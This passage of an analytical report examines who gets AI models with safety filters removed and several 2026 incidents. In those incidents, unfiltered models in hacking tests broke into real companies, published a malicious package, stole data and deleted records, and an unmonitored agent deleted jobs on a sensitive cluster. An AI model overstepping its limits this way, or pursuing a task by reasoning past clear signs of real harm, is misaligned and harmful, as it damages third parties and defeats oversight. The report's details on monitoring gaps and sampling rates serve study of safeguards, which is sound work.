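The evidence for poor alerts is stronger. When the Boston hospital changed its software, override rates for allergy, interaction and kidney function alerts all jumped in its intensive care units, although the units kept the same specialties and kinds of patient. The two sets of data are several years apart, so other things may have changed too, but it is hard to think of another reason why overrides of kidney alerts would become both more frequent and more often correct.

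Time pressure is a plausible cause, but its effect is harder to isolate. One study in Poly and colleagues' review found that doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors have less time, but they also treat different patients with different drugs, and the Seoul emergency department had an override rate of only 63.8%. The bedside studies offer better evidence. Nurses in Philadelphia with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than two. In Sweden, busy hours slowed the response to minor alarms much more than to severe ones, so time pressure appears to increase neglect mainly in the less dangerous cases.

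In many of the studies, most overrides reflected sound judgement, but doctors are not equally reliable in every situation. Cho and colleagues considered 36% of kidney alert overrides appropriate when the prescription was a renewal, but only 2 out of 43 when it was new. The most common reason doctors gave was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers accepted it in only about a third of cases. Shuttle managers reasoned similarly when they took each safe landing as evidence that the O-ring damage was tolerable. Past tolerance is good evidence against an allergy, which usually appears quickly, but much weaker evidence that a drug is safe for a patient whose kidneys are getting worse, because the drug may be accumulating.

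## Who gets AI models without safety filters

An AI laboratory usually decides in advance who may use a model without some of its safeguards, so it could keep a complete register of exemptions. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their programmes for outside security experts in some detail, but they disclose less about access for their own staff and contractors, who can get models earlier and with fewer safeguards.

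### Safeguards that come off separately

A public AI model typically has four kinds of protection, and a laboratory can remove one while leaving the others in place.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that tendency becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer can't turn this off for a single customer, so it has to supply a different version of the model. The most extreme such version is a helpful-only model.

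Blocking classifiers are separate programs, so the laboratory can switch them off for one account or one subject. Monitoring and logging let staff discover misuse after a request has gone through and close the account. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using websites. Permission limits control which files and networks an agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

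Someone with reduced-safeguard access normally uses a model that still has its refusal training, though published descriptions can be unclear about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. In tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so its refusal training was still working. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. This matters because once the classifiers are off, refusal training is the main remaining defence against a user who falsely claims permission to attack a system.

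### One model, two sets of filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

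Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity classifiers turned off. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. It also planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Each exemption therefore covers only one subject.

The filters greatly reduce what a model can do in the subjects they cover and have almost no effect elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. On a general science benchmark, the later Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and its less filtered counterpart scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

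Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from these models by default. The data retention exemption described earlier also covers Mythos 5.2 for some cybersecurity customers, so some of the organisations with the fewest filters also leave the fewest records. This exemption lasts only until Anthropic offers a system that runs the monitoring on data stored by the customer.

Anthropic chose the first partners in consultation with the US government. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary sent a letter, described by GovCon Wire, that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but did not specify how many. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical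 infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more filters, did not return until 1 July.

Fable 5 also returned with a stricter classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. A stricter filter reduces misuse by the public but gives legitimate users more reason to seek an exemption. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had already spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, the previous model, and that Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

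Anthropic has since moved towards formal applications. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of the company's Cyber Verification Program, which already covered its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The life sciences equivalent was at first open only to invited US organisations, according to R&D World, but researchers can now apply. Anthropic publishes who is eligible and on what terms, but it does not appear to publish how many applicants it refuses, which would show how selective the vetting is.

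### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. The public gets the standard GPT-5.5. Approved defenders get the same model with classifiers that block less, for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks that test a customer's own systems for weaknesses.

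OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The standard model refuses, but an approved defender gets the demonstration. If the defender then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 still refuses and GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI says its safeguards still block attacks on third parties. But a web address doesn't show who owns the site, so this protection depends heavily on how well OpenAI has checked the customer.

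OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive by changing its refusal training, whereas Anthropic produced Mythos 5 by lifting a separate filter from an unchanged model. Safety tests of OpenAI's standard model are therefore weaker evidence of how the permissive one behaves, so OpenAI has to test both.

To compensate for the weaker safeguards, OpenAI monitors for misuse and requires stronger verification for the most permissive model. Since June 2026, individuals with access to that model have also had to use logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system has this protection. The requirement matters because, when an exemption is tied to a named user, anyone who steals that user's account also gets the exemption.

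In May, OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the standard model. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, outperformed every other OpenAI model on the security tests described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, perhaps partly because it refuses fewer tasks. Either way, the customers with the fewest restrictions now have the model that completes the most hacking tasks.

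The new programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It is unclear how much safety filtering Blue switches off. The Hacker News (2026) says it has guardrails suited to defensive work, but also quotes OpenAI saying that Blue "removes those guardrails".

Exemptions can also reach people the lab never vetted. Security companies in an OpenAI partner programme may build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Every business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which uses a Mythos model to find and fix flaws in code. Access through a product is safer than direct access if the product permits only a few tasks, but safety then depends on the product's design rather than on who the user is.

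### Staff, evaluators, contractors and governments

Trusted customers are only one of the groups with exemptions. The table covers Anthropic, which has published the most about the others.

| Group | Who approves | Switched off | Left on | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal researchers | Anthropic, after a short review | Varies by project and can include refusal training | Monitoring of most use | Risk reports, partly redacted |
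| Dangerous-capability evaluators | Anthropic | Cyber classifiers, sometimes refusal training | Isolation and live monitoring of cyber tests, under rules from August 2026 | Test results |
| Early-access partners | Anthropic | Cyber safeguards, for some partners | The same protections if they run cyber tests | That some partners have this access, but not how many |
| Vetted outside users | Anthropic, at times with the US government | Classifiers for the approved subject | Refusal training and usually 30-day data retention | Eligibility and terms |
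| Data-labelling contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Outside vendors | Biological classifiers and the logging of flagged exchanges | Stored transcripts | A disclosure in August 2026 |
| Government customers | Anthropic | Cyber classifiers on Mythos models | Details not public | A combined count with companies |

Evaluators have the clearest reason to use a model without safeguards. Anthropic gives outside testers models with refusal training, without it, or both. It does this because a model without refusal training (a "helpful-only" model) shows what someone could do after defeating every safeguard, while a model with it shows what an ordinary user would get.

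After incidents in cybersecurity tests run without safeguards, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new conditions. Testers should isolate the model from the internet by default, check the isolation before each test, and run a monitor that can end the test. In August 2026, Anthropic was still writing similar conditions for outside partners who use Mythos 5.

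Anthropic reviews a model before its staff start using it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the company's account that this review has a "much shorter duration" than the one before public release and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. It also relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic monitors most, but not all, internal use.

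The contractors were hired to help train models by holding or rating conversations with them. About 50,000 of them had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Unlike the other routes, this one was partly a mistake, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

The public knows least about the models that governments get. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The models themselves behave differently, and outsiders can't check by how much.

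### The case for removing filters

The laboratories give two main reasons. The first is what Anthropic calls "accurate model capability testing". A tester who saw only the filtered Fable 5 would have wrongly concluded that the model could not carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic could not have decided how strong to make the filter.

The other reason is that defenders need the same skills as attackers. A security team often has to exploit a flaw to show that it is serious, and a request for help with this looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argued that capable models could help people find and fix flaws much faster. If a laboratory blocked such requests for everyone, defenders would lose a useful tool, while criminals would continue their attacks with other tools.

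Both reasons support removing classifiers that block answers, but neither justifies switching off monitoring, because a program that only records what a model does doesn't affect the measurement. Anthropic's new conditions for testers reflect this by combining reduced safeguards with live monitoring. A monitor that ends a test could distort the result, but only in tests where the model has already gone outside its permitted scope.

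Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, objected in September 2026 that models used inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards were not in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan also doubted that the tests published before a release represent how staff use the models.

Anthropic's Model 2 is an example of what worries Chan. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it internally without plans to release it. It has not been through the full set of tests that a public model gets. Somebody has to run a model to test it, and Anthropic first gave Model 2 to a limited group with better controls. But testing a model doesn't require staff to use it for everyday work. Chan's objection is strongest against everyday use, because the laboratory that approves the risk also benefits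 from the faster research.

### The 2025 safeguards report and current policy

The laboratories have known for some time that someone might abuse an exemption. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the protections the company introduced that May against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic already gave some vetted users models without the new classifiers. The report listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, one of which was to win approval as a trusted customer or steal such a customer's access key. Anthropic judged this unlikely because it vetted applicants, monitored their use, watched for leaked keys and set security requirements.

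The report also contains evidence of how much an exemption would help an attacker. Anthropic had invited people to defeat an early version of the classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four people got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic scored the answers for detail, and those from a helpful-only model averaged about 45% higher across the eight questions. Part of the gap arose because the testers stopped once they had a passing answer. Even so, unfiltered access would have saved an attacker days of work and probably given better answers.

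Anthropic also made a good argument for granting exemptions. Scientists whose legitimate work sets off the classifiers have less reason to look for ways around them because they can apply for an exemption. Refusing all exemptions could therefore increase the number of skilled people trying to defeat the filters.

The judgement that abuse was unlikely covered the customers Anthropic vetted, and no public evidence contradicts it for them. It did not hold for the contractors. Anthropic later wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

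Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that the controls on trusted users gave "equivalent levels of assurance" to the safeguards it removed. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), and now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all its deployed models. It is unclear from the history whether the equivalence test survived. The policy does recommend that, across the industry, no user should be able to raise the risk of catastrophe significantly, even a malicious employee with a high level of access, but this is weaker than a rule for each exemption.

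### Legal duties for internal use

California regulates internal use directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

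The Act requires a laboratory to publish a report on each new model only when it deploys the model. The legal definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A laboratory can therefore give a model to evaluators, and probably to data-labelling contractors, without first publishing a report.

European Union law is less clear. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks and report serious incidents. These duties mostly begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. Its explanatory text excludes models used for purely internal processes, but also provides that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow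 to show compliance, covers a model's whole life, including its development. It is therefore hard to tell whether the duties apply to a model like Model 2, which may never reach the market.

Neither law forbids laboratories from using a model without filters. Both require laboratories to assess risks, and California's also requires them to report to the state, but the laboratories still decide who gets an exemption.

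### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said less about their exemptions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. xAI's 2025 risk framework allows the company to reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners and government agencies, but does not explain how xAI chooses them.

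Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with the right skills can download one and train away its refusals without applying for an exemption. Meta can't monitor or withdraw the modified model. The idea of an exemption hardly applies here, because the developer can't enforce the restrictions it would be waiving.

None of the three companies appears to have published how many employees, contractors or partners use its models without filters, or who approves this. So outsiders can't tell whether these companies grant fewer exemptions than Anthropic or just disclose fewer.

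### Selection for danger by design

The trusted access programmes deliberately select for dangerous capabilities. This is partly the counting error described earlier, since the classifiers cover only dangerous subjects. But the programmes also give the most capable models to the organisations with the most important systems. SecurityWeek reported that the expansion of Mythos access focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

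High capability is only part of hazard, however. Expected loss also depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model, and vetting is supposed to reduce that. Suppose a filter stops a share k of attempts at misuse, and a vetted user is v times less likely than a member of the public to make one. If each attempt would do equal damage, a vetted user without the filter is no more dangerous than an ordinary user with it only when:

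v ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The better a filter is, the more vetting must reduce misuse for an exemption to give equivalent assurance. Vetting must make misuse at least ten times less likely if the filter stops 90% of attempts, and at least a hundred times less likely if it stops 99%. A bank's security team may well meet that standard. The contractors probably did not, since many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even a relatively unskilled attacker.

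The calculation leaves out accidents. Vetting makes a customer less likely to misuse a model but doesn't make the model less likely to take a harmful action by itself. Anthropic wrote that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such actions, because they reward a model for persistence and run many thousands of times. Even completely trustworthy evaluators are combining an unreleased model, a dangerous task and reduced safeguards. Evaluation is the route most clearly built to put exemptions where the hazard is highest, and its safety depends far more on isolation and monitoring than on who the evaluators are.

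## AI incidents in which the safeguards were switched off

In July and August 2026, two AI laboratories and a government tester disclosed five sets of incidents in which models ran without some of their usual safeguards. Three happened in tests of hacking ability, where the testers had deliberately removed the filters. The other two happened during Anthropic's everyday work, on the platforms where contractors help train its models and on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources.

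| Case | What was off | On purpose? | For how long | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Blocking classifiers and misuse monitoring | Yes, but the internet connection was a mistake | Seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each | Break-ins at outside organisations, stolen data, deleted records | Anthropic, in one case about seven months later |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Classifiers, some refusals, monitoring of the models' reasoning | Yes | At least 8 to 19 July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face, some private data taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
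| UK AI Security Institute's hacking test | Cyber classifiers and isolation from the internet | Yes | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 19 actions against real targets | The institute |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | Biological classifiers and the log of what they flagged | No | About 11 months | None found | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agents | Logging, monitoring and permission checks | Partly | One task | Many deleted computing jobs | Anthropic, after the jobs disappeared |

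### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits. The classifiers and misuse monitoring were off, but the model still had its safety training.

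In July, Anthropic counted six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had broken into real organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

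PyPI's automated security removed the package, the only sign of any response at the time. Anthropic found the rest only when it searched in late July. Each run involved at least ten hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm, and Anthropic conceded that one would have helped.

Occasional spot checks would have done much less. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic did monitor some internal traffic, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, puts the sampling rate for the traffic where the incidents happened at 0.2%.

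The company's first count was also too low. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs.

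The blogger thezvi sees this as a problem for Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk. That argument relies partly on Anthropic noticing serious misbehaviour in its logs, but here it noticed nothing until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, their written reasoning indicated that they believed it, and they followed the exercise's instructions. On this reading, the incidents happened almost entirely because the isolation was missing.

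Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited what the models could see and re-ran them from chosen points in the transcripts. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given clearer signs that it was on the real internet, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging finding in July, but the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better,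 because it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Once the exemption was in force, with the filters and monitoring off and the isolation missing, only the models' own training protected real companies from the exercise. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Unlike the original exercise, the replica was a simulation, so the rates on the open internet may differ. But even a much lower rate would be too high for training to be the only safeguard.

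Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything. That is probably right, but laboratories have the best reason to remove the filters when they test hacking ability, which is also when a model is most likely to do something the filters would have stopped.

### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a difficult test of how well they can attack software. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model for internal use only. OpenAI said it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

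OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller list of the missing safeguards. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and without the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have. OpenAI also didn't use its programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, though it was already running them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. The main remaining protection was isolation from the internet, which failed even though OpenAI had tested and validated it.

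OpenAI resumed its hacking tests around 8 July, after an outage, and by 11 July the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on the company's internal network on 19 July, and the next day its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw a model reach the internet during training, which it should not have been able to do. When other staff dealt with the outage in early July, the managers in charge did not realise how significant this was. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first such access and the alarm. Staff had already seen the warning sign, but it did not reach the people who could act on it, and switching on a monitor would not have fixed that.

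The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. Both can be true, because the 19 July alarm concerned OpenAI's network and came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. As part of the same activity, the models used four accounts on other online services and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but it had to interrupt some of its most important training runs.

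Most of the trouble came from tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 but 93% of those the models discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI attributes this to the models rarely giving up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and trying riskier methods the longer they worked.

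OpenAI exempted the whole test, but the hazard varied enormously within it. A narrower waiver, covering only tasks with a known solution, would have avoided most of the danger. It would also have limited what OpenAI could learn, since laboratories use unsolved tasks to find out whether a new model can do what no earlier one could.

Some of the models read the messages, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and declined to join in, even though OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. But enough others carried on that these refusals did not change the outcome for Hugging Face.

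### The UK institute's test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident on 4 August. An AI agent created fake online identities to gain access to secure systems in tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026).

In this case, the missing filters and the internet connection were both deliberate, according to ai.rud.is. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs (8%), models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute described the activity as "potentially harmful" and directed at real people and organisations.

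That 8% is about two thousand times the rate implied by Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of internet access. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model might have reached the internet, across many kinds of exercise, whereas the institute ran a single challenge with the connection open throughout. The split of 17 to two isn't evidence that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model unless both models had a similar number of runs.

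The timing is harder to excuse, because the institute's runs began four days after OpenAI had told the public that models without filters had attacked a real company. Having chosen to connect the models, the institute was relying on their judgement and on its own staff to keep them away from real targets. But it found and published the problem within about a week, far faster than Anthropic had found its own incidents.

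The argument for connecting a test to the internet is realism. Real attackers have internet access, so an isolated test may understate what a model could do for them. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the benefit of realism against the danger. If testers do want the connection, they need a compensating control other than isolation.

The incident also led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" in August. According to ai.rud.is, the institute's findings were the main cause. Anthropic said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it was allowing for greater uncertainty. It had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts at the time.

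### Eleven months without biological filters

Nobody decided to grant Anthropic's largest exemption. Its classifiers against biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not run on any traffic from its contractor platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

According to The Next Web, the cause was a software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no warning.

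The second effect is probably why the gap lasted so long. When Anthropic eventually had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed during the period, it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, an average of between three and four a day. If the log had stayed on, it would have shown roughly that many flags beside answers that nobody had blocked, and anyone who checked would have seen within about a week that the filter wasn't working. Sonnet 5 and the original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same transcripts, but a rough match would have been enough to reveal the failure.

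With both functions off, the platforms produced no flags, just as they would have if nobody had asked about anything dangerous. Wright and colleagues found the same problem in hospitals, where users have no reason to complain when an alert fails to fire. But some contractors were assigned to red-team the models, which means trying to get harmful answers out of them, so months without a single flag should have looked odd.

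Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teamers. An attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a red-teaming role would have served the purpose. Their questions would have looked just like ordinary red-teaming. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. If ten of the 378 had been genuine attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest amount of work for a company of Anthropic's size.

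Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained help. thezvi is less sure about that general argument, since someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer. The search gives some independent support to Anthropic's conclusion, but it depends on an automated reader, and Anthropic's first automated search for hacking incidents missed one.

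The possibility of similar gaps in other settings may be more troubling than this one. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as seeing "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its risk assessment for that month from very low to low.

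The same platforms had another failure that spring. A few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without its biological classifiers. The first warning again came from outside Anthropic, through a tip in April, and the company ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

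### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

The fifth case is the smallest and the most like ordinary office work. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor monitored it automatically. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored. Because of outdated instructions, these agents ran without the checks that normally make an agent ask permission before a risky action.

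One of the agents deleted a large number of computing jobs running on the cluster. As ai.rud.is points out, people discovered the incident because of these deletions. If the agent had done something less visible, such as copying files, Anthropic might still not know.

Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but admits it cannot confirm this because there are no logs. The missing logs delayed discovery and made it impossible to tell an error from something worse. In the contractor case, the transcripts still existed, so staff could go back to them.

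Three protections were off at once, and probably no single person had approved the combination. Somebody had left the employee out of the monitoring, and somebody else, perhaps much earlier, had written instructions that skipped the permission checks. Each decision may have seemed reasonable by itself. This resembles Rasmussen's account of departments that each remove a little protection without knowing what the others have removed.

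Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. But in August its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters, according to the risk report as quoted by thezvi.

### Whether the exemptions followed the hazard

The three hacking tests were exempt because the work was dangerous. A laboratory removes its cyber filters to find out how dangerous a model is, so the covariance between exemption and hazard is positive by design. But a cyber filter acts only on hacking requests, so comparing these tests with tests of essay writing would repeat one of the counting errors described at the start. A fair comparison would be limited to hacking tests and would measure whether the riskier ones are exempt more often. Anthropic says that running such tests without the filters is standard. If so, nearly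 all of them are exempt, and there is little variation to compare.

There is better evidence on whether the incidents fell on exempt work. Anthropic's much wider second search, described earlier, found nothing of similar severity outside its hacking tests, so the incidents are unlikely to be concentrated there merely because of where Anthropic looked. However, all four happened in exercises built by the same partner, with the same fault. They are closer to one repeated failure than to four separate ones, and a different faulty supplier might have caused incidents in quite different work.

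The contractor platforms need separate treatment because everyone on them, harmless raters and red-teamers alike, was exempt from the biological filters. Within the platforms, the covariance between exemption and risk is therefore exactly zero. Nobody chose these users because their work was dangerous. The problems were the exemption's scope and its invisibility. Anthropic had intended it for its own staff, but it spread to 50,000 outsiders.

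An analyst who pooled data from the platforms and Anthropic's public service might still find clustering. The contractors included people paid to ask dangerous questions, and many of the vendors had screened them poorly, so they may well have been riskier on average than the public. The data would then show exemptions falling on riskier users, even if the cause was a software mistake and not a selection effect or a justified decision.

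The incident with the unmonitored agents is consistent with exemptions clustering where risk is highest, but it cannot establish that pattern. It involved one exempt employee and one highly sensitive computing cluster. To tell whether the pattern is general, we would need to know how many employees are exempt from monitoring and how many of them work on ordinary machines.

No laboratory appears to publish what share of its users, staff or test runs operate without each safeguard, let alone at each level of hazard. The known incidents cannot replace these figures, because they include only what companies found and chose to disclose. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report, and that the model's published comments included an objection that the company had redacted one important incident in full. Most of what outsiders know comes from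 two laboratories, which may look worse than their competitors only because they have disclosed more.

### Filters or isolation

Anthropic wrote in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its hacking incidents. In its later assessment, it added that the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated from the internet as intended. Both claims can be true, because either protection could have been enough by itself. But they suggest different lessons, and each has a weakness.

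The evidence mostly supports the claim about filters. When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the transcripts, Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that screen an agent's risky actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that stop a run as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that checks the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries Anthropic most.

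But the cyber classifiers would also have blocked the exercise itself, as they did in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5. With the classifiers on, the models would probably never have reached a real company, but Anthropic would have learned nothing about what the models could do. The claim is therefore a good argument for keeping the classifiers on released models, but it is of little use to someone designing the next test.

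A major advantage of isolation is that it doesn't affect the measurement. A model without internet access can still show everything it can do to a made-up company. Isolation would almost certainly have been enough to prevent Anthropic's four incidents, since the models reached the internet only because someone had left the connection open.

OpenAI's case counts against relying on isolation alone, because its models reached Hugging Face even though it had isolated the test and checked the isolation. The number of runs is another reason to add a second barrier. If isolation fails in one run out of 10,000, then 141,006 runs would produce about 14 failures. A separate live monitor that catches nine out of ten would leave one or two. In practice, failures come in batches because one wrong setting exposes every run on the same machines, which makes a second barrier even more valuable. Anthropic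 itself now describes secure infrastructure as only one of several layers a test needs.

Monitoring is the more promising second barrier, because most of it does not interfere with the test. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face, and that its automatic reviewer of agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. The company also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This would be an easy protection to add if the models scored just as well under those conditions.

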